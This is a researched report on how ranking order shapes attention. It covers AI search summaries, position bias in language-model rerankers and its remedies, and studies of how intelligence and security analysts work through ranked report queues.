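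An AI summary can also cite sites that are missing from the list below it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found that nearly 30 percent of the sites cited in overviews did not appear in the first page of results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that AI answers also varied more than ordinary results when researchers repeated the same search.

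Readers seldom check the selection. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which adding links to sources increased people's trust in AI answers even when the links were wrong. This resembles trust bias, because people take a feature of the presentation as a sign of quality. Opinions of the summaries are mixed, though. Of 33 people who answered Allawati and colleagues' questions about trust, 15 found the ordinary results more trustworthy and 12 found the overview more trustworthy. Eight mentioned a need to check the overview's claims, but only 1 percent of visits in the Pew data led to a cited source.

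A summary may still show people more items than they would have opened. Lee and colleagues calculate that the Post's readers covered the equivalent of 5.6 news topics with AI answers and 4.6 without. But they counted an answer as read once it was on the screen, and inferred its topics from the articles it cited. The range of topics in the articles each reader opened didn't differ significantly with or without AI answers.

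### How input order changes a model's ranking

Many search and recommendation systems now use a language model as a reranker. A faster program first picks perhaps 25 candidates, then software pastes their descriptions one after another into the model's input, and the model ranks them. The order of the candidates in the input affects the model's ranking, even though they are a set and their order shouldn't matter.

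*One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) traces the problem to two features of the usual design. The model processes text from left to right, so its treatment of the tenth film can draw on the nine before it but not the fifteen after it. The model also encodes the distance between words, and a film near the end of the input is further from the description of the user's tastes. In the paper's tests, preventing candidates from influencing one another improved stability much more than equalizing the distances did.

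Training can add a third cause. Qiao, Huang and colleagues point out in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) that relevant passages tend to come early in the data used to train rerankers, because an earlier ranking put them there. A model trained on such data can learn that early items are usually better. This learned preference is much like a person's trust in a decent ranking, and it is just as misleading when the order is poor.

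The basic test for position bias is to give a model the same items in many random orders and compare its rankings. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, did this with 20 orders of 25 films or books. They read each ranking from the model's probabilities to remove the randomness of text generation, so any difference had to come from the input order. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance agreement, the average agreement for three models ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. This means that two runs on the same items ordered 15 to 21 percent of pairs differently, on average.

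In another test, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, moved a film with no sign of being relevant to the user through each of the 25 input positions and left the rest of the list alone. Averaged over the test lists, the film's output rank differed by 3.09 places between the best and worst input positions, compared with 0.06 for a model built to ignore order. The best positions were in the early middle of the input, while the first position and those near the end were worse. Since 3.09 is a difference between averages, some films in some lists must have moved further.

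This shape doesn't hold for language models in general. Bito and colleagues found that later positions did better in a version of the same model without extra training for the task. Qiao and colleagues found that rerankers did worse when the relevant passage came late. AI shopping agents vary too. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), they chose the first option in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials, but *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that 13 of 17 models were sensitive to order and typically favoured the option they viewed second.

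Order seems to matter more when the items give the model less information. Zhang and colleagues tried 50 random orders for each list and counted the irrelevant items that normally ranked outside the top five but entered the top five under at least one order. The share was 12 percent for films, which had detailed descriptions, and 48 percent for books, which had sparser data. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, the preference for the first option rose to about 65 percent when the other signals were weak.

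Larger models were not reliably better in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but the largest had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found large position effects in the more capable Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a different pattern in each, but newer models have replaced all three. How large the bias is in the best models of late 2026 is an open question.

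Unless the input list is shuffled, a model's output, like a click log, can't separate the effect of position from the effect of relevance. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave four models products in the order Amazon's search returned them. The models largely kept that order, and the last product almost never reached the top. Jin and colleagues conclude that the earlier ranking constrains the model's. But the last product may also have been the worst match, in which case a model with no position bias would also have ranked it last.

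### One bias feeding another

People pay less attention to items further down a list mainly because reading on takes effort and the next item seems less likely to be worth it. A language model processes every candidate in its input, and its position bias comes from how it combines them. There is therefore no reason to expect the weight it gives items to decline steadily from the top, and an attention curve measured on people can't correct for its bias.

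A language model's position bias is much easier to measure than a person's, because the model can process the same 25 items in 20 orders within minutes, with no memory of earlier runs. People remember a list they have already read, so randomized swaps need thousands of users, some of whom see a worse ranking.

A model's position bias is also easier to overlook, because the reader sees only the finished list or summary and not the input order. Suppose a model should have ranked an article fourth but puts it seventh because of where it came in the input. Fewer people will look at it in a list, and nobody will see it if the system writes a summary from the top five. The usage log will show only that people ignored the article. Unless engineers have saved the order that the model received, they will correct for human attention when the model's bias was the cause.

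These tests cover ranking and choosing, not writing summaries, so they don't show how often input order determines what a summary omits. Qiao and colleagues cite work in which models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of a long input.

### Remedies and their costs

Several remedies work without retraining the model. In tests by Bito and colleagues, combining the rankings from three shuffled inputs raised agreement from 0.58–0.70 to 0.72–0.80 but took three times the computation. Having the model pick the best item one at a time, with the remaining items reshuffled before each new pick, raised agreement to 0.76–0.83, but a list of 25 took 25 runs.

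Calibration estimates the model's preference for each position and subtracts it. Lv, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Emptiness*, measured that preference by giving the model a list of empty passages. The correction raised a very small model's average ranking quality (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.50 to 0.55 on web searches, but a model about ten times larger improved only from 0.660 to 0.662. Calibrating the small model worked at least as well as averaging its results over ten shuffles of the list, and took one extra run.

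A calibration method can treat input positions equally on average and still produce unstable rankings. Another method that Bito and colleagues tested gave items from every input position a similar chance of reaching the top five, yet agreement between runs fell below 0.13. An office that checked only the average for each position would conclude that the method had worked.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training on shuffled lists reduced the share of irrelevant films that some order could lift into the top five only from 12.0 to 11.7 percent. Penalizing the model during training whenever two orders gave different scores cut that share to 0.7 percent. Qiao and colleagues combined balanced training orders with a correction from click research that gives more weight to underrepresented moves between input and output positions. Average ranking quality on shuffled inputs rose from 49.8 to 52.0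 out of 100, but the method did slightly worse than other methods when the relevant passage was already among the first few.

The most thorough remedy is to build a model that can't use the order. The design in *One Pass, Any Order* does this by scoring each candidate without reference to the others. On film lists, it had higher agreement than a conventional model given the same training (0.988 versus 0.886) but lower ranking quality (0.82 versus 0.85). Because it scores candidates separately, it also can't detect when two of them contain the same information.

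## How far the findings carry over to intelligence analysts

An analyst decides how far to read and what to make of each report, whether a scoring model, a language model or a colleague put the reports in order. Researchers have watched analysts search, interviewed them about their work and given them evidence in stages. The studies are mostly small, and none of those on intelligence analysts moved the same report between ranks, so they can't show how attention falls with rank. They are more useful for checking whether analysts share the habits of other readers.

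### What analysts open and what they miss

Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, watched ten professional analysts work out why the Ariane 5 rocket exploded on its first flight in 1996 and what followed from the accident. The analysts had 7 to 30 years of experience but did not specialize in the subject. They had three to four hours, keyword search software and a database of about 2,000 published reports, roughly 60 percent of them about the accident. The researchers judged nine of the reports especially informative. Eight analysts produced usable results.

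All eight analysts narrowed their search until the number of results looked manageable, which ranged from 22 to 419 reports. Each then used titles and dates to choose between 4 and 29 reports to open, and based their briefing mainly on one to four of them. Everyone missed some of the nine best reports without knowing it. The table compares the four analysts who relied mainly on at least some of those nine with the four who relied mainly on other reports.

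| Average per analyst | Relied on the best reports | Relied on others |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 10.5 | 11 |
| Minutes spent | 78 | 32 |
| Reports opened | 22 | 7 |
| Best reports opened, out of nine | 3 | 0.5 |
| Inaccurate statements in the briefing | 0 | 1.5 |

Patterson and colleagues looked for other explanations, including search skill and subject knowledge, and concluded that the better group was simply more persistent. Its members spent less time on each report they opened, about three and a half minutes compared with four and a half in the other group. The study had only four people in each group and assigned nobody to be persistent, so it can't prove that reading more would have corrected the other group's mistakes. But experience doesn't explain the difference between the groups.

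The published figures also show roughly at what stage the analysts missed the best reports. Eight analysts had 72 chances between them to open one of the nine reports, and took 14. In 29 of the 58 misses, the report wasn't in the analyst's final search results. In the other 29, it was there but the analyst didn't open it. (The article gives two different counts for one analyst, but the split is close to even with either.) Better ranking of the results could have prevented only the second kind of miss.

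Titles were a poor guide to quality. "Europe: Causes of Ariane 5 failure" was an inaccurate translation, while "Board faults Ariane 5 software" was one of the nine best reports. The software could sort results by relevance or date, and Patterson and colleagues didn't analyse the ranks of the reports people opened. The study is therefore evidence that analysts may read little of a list, but not evidence of position bias.

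One analyst stopped after seven reports because, judging by their titles, the rest seemed to contain nothing new. Relying on an article from the day after the explosion, the analyst said in the briefing that the explosion had ended a scientific satellite programme. Stopping at that point is sensible for someone who just wants an answer, but here the analyst never opened later reports that described plans to rebuild the satellites.

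The same analyst did open a report that contradicted another part of the briefing, the explanation of why the rocket had swerved, but apparently missed the conflict. It was the last report of the session, and the analyst was looking for something else in it. A colleague noticed the same conflict and chose the more authoritative source. *Communicating Intel to Decision-Makers* (2023) likewise found that analysts' reading ranges from a quick scan to a thorough read. Like web searchers, analysts examine less than a record of what they opened suggests.

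### Pressure to miss nothing

Pirolli and Card, who applied the biologists' foraging theory to information, later studied intelligence analysts directly. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) includes interviews that they and Susan Hutchins conducted with ten military analysts. It divides analysis into a foraging loop, in which analysts search, filter and read, and a sensemaking loop, in which they build an explanation and test it against the evidence. Analysts keep moving between the two because a new explanation changes what is worth looking for.

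A queue that analysts work through once from top to bottom suits intelligence analysis badly, because a later report can make an earlier one relevant. Suppose an analyst dismisses a report about a rented warehouse at nine o'clock, and at noon reads that a suspect has bought fertilizer. The warehouse report now matters, but it has left the queue. Most click models treat an item's relevance as fixed, so they can't represent this change.

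Several interviewees described constant pressure not to miss anything, although they expected about 90 percent of the incoming material to be useless. The pressure was especially strong in tactical work, where an analyst might need to warn a ship's crew of an approaching aircraft hours ahead. In strategic work, by contrast, one analyst had six weeks to assess whether the president of the Philippines would fall from power, and began by reading travel books. Strategic analysts are closer to the people in the Ariane exercise because they have a question to answer, rather than a stream of material to clear as tactical analysts do.

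These accounts describe what analysts feel they should do, and they may exaggerate how much analysts actually read. The interviewees also admitted that they tended to discount information they didn't expect and to give more weight to the types of data they understood best.

### When early reports colour later ones

A ranking determines what an analyst reads first and what goes unread. Experiments with military personnel suggest that early reports can affect how people weigh later ones.

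Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, asked pairs of Army intelligence analysts which of three routes an enemy would probably take in an attack. The analysts then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports favoured one of the two most likely routes, three favoured the other, and nine were neutral. This balanced evidence gave the analysts little reason to become more confident in their first choice, yet their confidence started high and tended to rise. They usually recognized contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight, and sometimes attributed them to enemy deception. Deception is a real possibility in war, but suspecting it mainly in contrary reports would suggest bias.

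In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues tested 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. Participants read four batches of evidence, 60 pieces in all, about the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. After each batch, they divided 100 points among three explanations. The early batches favoured two of the explanations, and the later ones contained more evidence against those two than against the third.

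On average, the explanation that led after the first batch of evidence still led after the last. Cheikes and colleagues consider this weak evidence that people cling to their first view, because participants disagreed with the researchers about how strong the evidence was. A clearer result was that the more a participant believed an explanation, the more favourably they rated the next batch of evidence for it (a correlation of 0.31). Participants mostly gave extra weight to evidence that supported the explanation they favoured, and reversed the meaning of a piece of evidence in only 14 of 984 ratings.

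The correlation was 0.23 among those with analysis experience and 0.47 among the rest. This is the most direct sign that experience protects analysts, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and the test treated repeated ratings by the same person as separate observations. A structured technique in which people rate each piece of evidence against every explanation reduced the bias among those without experience but made no difference in the experienced group.

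Neither experiment reversed the order of the evidence. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes research that did, with officers who operated Patriot air defence missiles. The same information in two different orders could lead them to different conclusions, whether they worked alone or in pairs. They went with their earlier impression if they could explain away the latest information, and with the latest information if they couldn't. According to Cheikes and colleagues, Adelman's 1997 work on this question used only five critical pieces of information, far fewer than an analyst sees in a shift.

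In a ranked queue, this effect would matter most when many reports bear on the same question, and it should be small when the tips are unrelated. A model that has learned from past cases will tend to put reports that fit a familiar pattern first. An analyst who reaches a report that breaks the pattern at rank 150 may already be half convinced of something else. In the office's records this would look like trust bias, since a low-ranked report gets a harsh reading, but it would happen even if the analyst didn't know that a machine had ranked the reports. Hiding the scores wouldn't help, but giving a second analyst the same reports in a different order might.

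### A trial with ranked emails

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) comes closer to a direct test of ranking, although its participants work in computer security. Each of 167 security analysts triaged 25 emails, five of which were malicious. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. Two other groups saw them in an order based on an AI agent's verdicts, but only one knew about the agent.

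In the ordered version, the top five emails were four malicious ones and a harmless one that represented a false alarm by the agent. The other 19 harmless emails ranked below these, and among them was one malicious email that represented a miss. That email is the equivalent of a true lead near the bottom of an intelligence queue.

The design separates influences that click data mix together. Comparing the control group with the group that didn't know about the AI agent isolates the effect of the order, and comparing the two groups that saw the same order isolates the effect of knowing about the agent. The researchers recorded accuracy and time for each type of email, so they could tell a hasty dismissal from a careful one.

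But the trial couldn't measure how far down a list people choose to read, because everyone had to sort all 25 emails. Each analyst also had only one chance to catch the agent's miss. And the order changed how common malicious emails were in each part of the list. They made up 20 percent of emails throughout the random list, but 80 percent at the top of the ordered list and 5 percent below. Analysts might have missed the low-ranked malicious email because they had just seen a run of harmless ones, even if they ignored the ranking.

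In normal use, the product closes every email that the agent judges harmless, so no analyst sees those emails, including any harmful ones the agent missed. *SmartBook* (2023) tested AI-drafted situation reports with ten intelligence analysts and examined whether they found the system useful and trustworthy, a question that doesn't involve rank.

### Web search and the queue compared

Without measurements of analysts' attention by rank, the best alternative is to identify how their work differs from web search and infer how each difference should affect the decline in attention down the list. The table gives the likely direction of each effect. "Flatter" means that attention falls less steeply with rank than in web search.

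| Feature of the queue | Attention decay | Trust bias |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts want every lead, not one answer | Flatter | Probably weaker |
| A miss can be very costly | Flatter, if there is time | Unclear |
| Analysts have a duty to clear the queue | Flatter for opening reports, less so for care | Possibly stronger |
| The screen shows scores | Steeper | Stronger |
| Analysts seldom learn of their errors | Unclear | Harder to correct |
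| Each report takes longer to read | Steeper | Weaker, unless analysts rush |
| Analysts know the ranking well | Depends on its record | Depends on its record |

The best-supported reason to expect analysts to read further down a list is that they need every lead. Health librarians said they read much further than lawyers do. But the Ariane analysts, who wanted one explanation, opened only a small part of their lists, so how far analysts read depends more on the assignment than on the profession. Trust bias should also weaken when analysts can escalate as many reports as they like. Someone choosing one restaurant can use rank to break a tie, but an analyst with two equally worrying reports can escalate both. No experiment covered here has tested that reasoning.

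The theory of stopping predicts that people will read further when a miss does more harm, though not much further if the ranking is very good. The analysts' accounts of pressure fit this prediction. However, an individual analyst may worry more about being blamed for a miss than about the harm it does, and would then take more care with high-scored reports.

Requiring analysts to clear the queue should reduce attention decay more than anything else, provided the office enforces the requirement and allows enough time. If the hours stay the same, analysts may open every report but read less carefully. Participants in Patterson and colleagues' study normally checked important facts against independent sources, but said they tended to skip these checks when their workload was heavy. Analysts who have to clear the queue must also judge every report, and the score gives them a quick way to do so.

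Unlike a queue with visible scores, ordinary web search shows people the order of items but not how far apart they are. An analyst who sees a score of 0.03 at rank 60 has a better reason to stop there than one who sees only the rank. Child-protection supervisors acted on the scores they saw, whereas rank alone had no detectable effect on people's ratings in the Covid-19 search experiments. If analysts are like those searchers, hiding the scores could do more to reduce trust bias than disguising the order.

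Someone who opens a useless web page usually knows it within seconds. Bryant (2014) writes in *Information foraging theory*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, that analysts rarely get feedback because the outcome becomes known only long after the analysis. In experiments with rare targets, feedback made people more reluctant to report them, so a lack of feedback may slightly reduce misses at the bottom of a queue. But it also prevents analysts from finding out whether they trust a ranking too much or too little. The little feedback they get is probably one-sided, since a colleague may reply to a report an analyst escalates but has no reason to mention one the analyst dismissed.

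The time an analyst spends on each report limits how far down the queue they can get. One analyst told Patterson and colleagues about a request to find out everything about a country's military command within 24 hours. A keyword search returned 42,000 documents, and the analyst estimated that a person could scan 15,000 messages in a day. Over a full 24 hours, that is less than six seconds per message. Most of the professional searchers surveyed earlier reported spending about five minutes per result, which would allow 96 results in an eight-hour shift. An analyst could therefore stop at rank 96 or reach the end of a long queue, depending on what counts as reading. Analysts who have only seconds for each report have little to go on except its title, source and score.

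Familiarity with a ranking could increase or reduce trust in it. Some of the analysts Pirolli describes relied on databases they had grown comfortable with, which could lead them to wrong conclusions. Others distrusted software whose results seemed "out of whack". Inspectors who received an algorithm's picks often preferred their own, and in Senegal they had good reason to. An analyst may therefore be less inclined than a web searcher to believe that the top items belong there, particularly after a few weeks of poor rankings.

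Intelligence analysts also face deception, which makes neglecting the lower ranks more dangerous. Bryant lists an opponent's attempts to hide and mislead among the things that set military intelligence apart from other research. A hotel wants to be at the top of Expedia's list, but a smuggler wants every report about a shipment to look routine. If such deception fools the scoring model, some of the most important reports will be near the bottom of the queue.

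### Two hundred reports and ten true leads

An invented example shows how not looking and misjudging combine. A model ranks 200 reports, ten of which are true leads. Analysts read the top 20 carefully, get through much of the next 60 and see little of the rest. The number of leads they find at each group of ranks is:

leads found = true leads × chance of examination × chance of recognition once examined

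| Ranks | True leads | Examined | Recognized | Found | Never read | Read and dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 21–80 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.54 |
| 81–200 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.10 |
| Total | 10 | | | 5.86 | 3.00 | 1.14 |

On average, the analysts find about 5.9 leads, miss 3.0 because they never read them, and read but dismiss another 1.1. They read 68 of the 200 reports. Unread leads are the larger problem, and one response is to require analysts to read every report. Another is to improve their judgment so that they recognize 90 percent of the leads they read at every rank. The next table shows what each change would achieve.

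| | Found | Never read | Read and dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5.9 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Everything read, same recognition | 7.6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Same reading, 90 percent recognized | 6.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Both changes | 9.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Better judgment alone adds only 0.4 leads, because analysts never see most of the leads it would help with. If they read the whole queue, the same improvement adds 1.4 leads. An office that tested a remedy for trust bias on its current queue might conclude that the remedy hardly works, even though it would be worthwhile if analysts finished the queue.

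Reading everything takes another 132 reports and finds 1.7 more leads. Finishing ranks 21 to 80 takes 24 of those reports and finds 0.84 leads, or one for every 29 reports. Finishing ranks 81 to 200 takes the other 108 and finds 0.9, or one for every 120. Whether that is too many reports per lead depends on what a lead is worth and how long a report takes to read.

The calculation also assumes that analysts recognize leads equally well when they read faster. At five minutes per report, the original 68 reports take 5 hours and 40 minutes. Reading all 200 in the same time leaves 1.7 minutes for each. If reading faster reduced recognition by 23 percent at every rank, the analysts would find no more leads than when they left most of the queue unread.

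The low recognition rate for true leads at the bottom of the queue isn't necessarily due to bias. A true lead may be ranked 150th because the report is vague, which would also make it harder for analysts to recognize. The score, the preceding reports and fatigue may also contribute. Placing equally clear test reports at different ranks would show how much of the decline is due to factors other than the reports themselves.

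The result of the example also depends on the source of the attention figures. In an experiment on a search engine for scientific articles, estimated attention at rank 21 was about 0.12 of its level at rank 1. If an office applied that figure to every report below rank 20, it would expect 4.4 leads to go unread instead of 3.0. It might then hire staff to read reports that its analysts were already reading, and give too little thought to the ones they read and dismissed.

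### Training and accountability

Analysts may well do better than web searchers. They know that relevant material can be anywhere, and their training stresses independent sources and alternative explanations. They may also have to account for what they missed. The experienced participants in the USS Iowa experiment showed less bias than the others, and the more persistent half of the Ariane group made no false statements.

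Expertise may not protect analysts from order effects, since it has seldom done so for economists and physicists reading lists of papers or radiologists judging images. In the Ariane study, the less thorough analysts were as experienced as their colleagues. Training helped people judge reports, but only those they had opened.

Accountability can also work against thoroughness. One analyst in Pirolli's interviews said that anyone reporting a sighting outside the expected pattern should add reasons why it may be wrong, because of the need to "watch your back". Software that logs every dismissal could also discourage analysts from reading far down the queue, because an analyst who wrongly dismisses a doubtful report at rank 180 leaves evidence of a mistake, while one who never gets that far can blame the workload. Whether accountability flattens attention decay probably depends on whether anyone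 also has to answer for the unread reports.

Attention probably falls less steeply among analysts who have to clear a queue than among people searching the web, as long as the analysts have enough time. Analysts with a single question to answer may stop almost as early as web searchers. There is less reason to expect analysts to judge low-ranked reports better than searchers do. A searcher who dislikes the lower results can leave, but an analyst on duty has to keep making decisions through hundreds of poor reports, and rare true cases are easiest to miss under those conditions.
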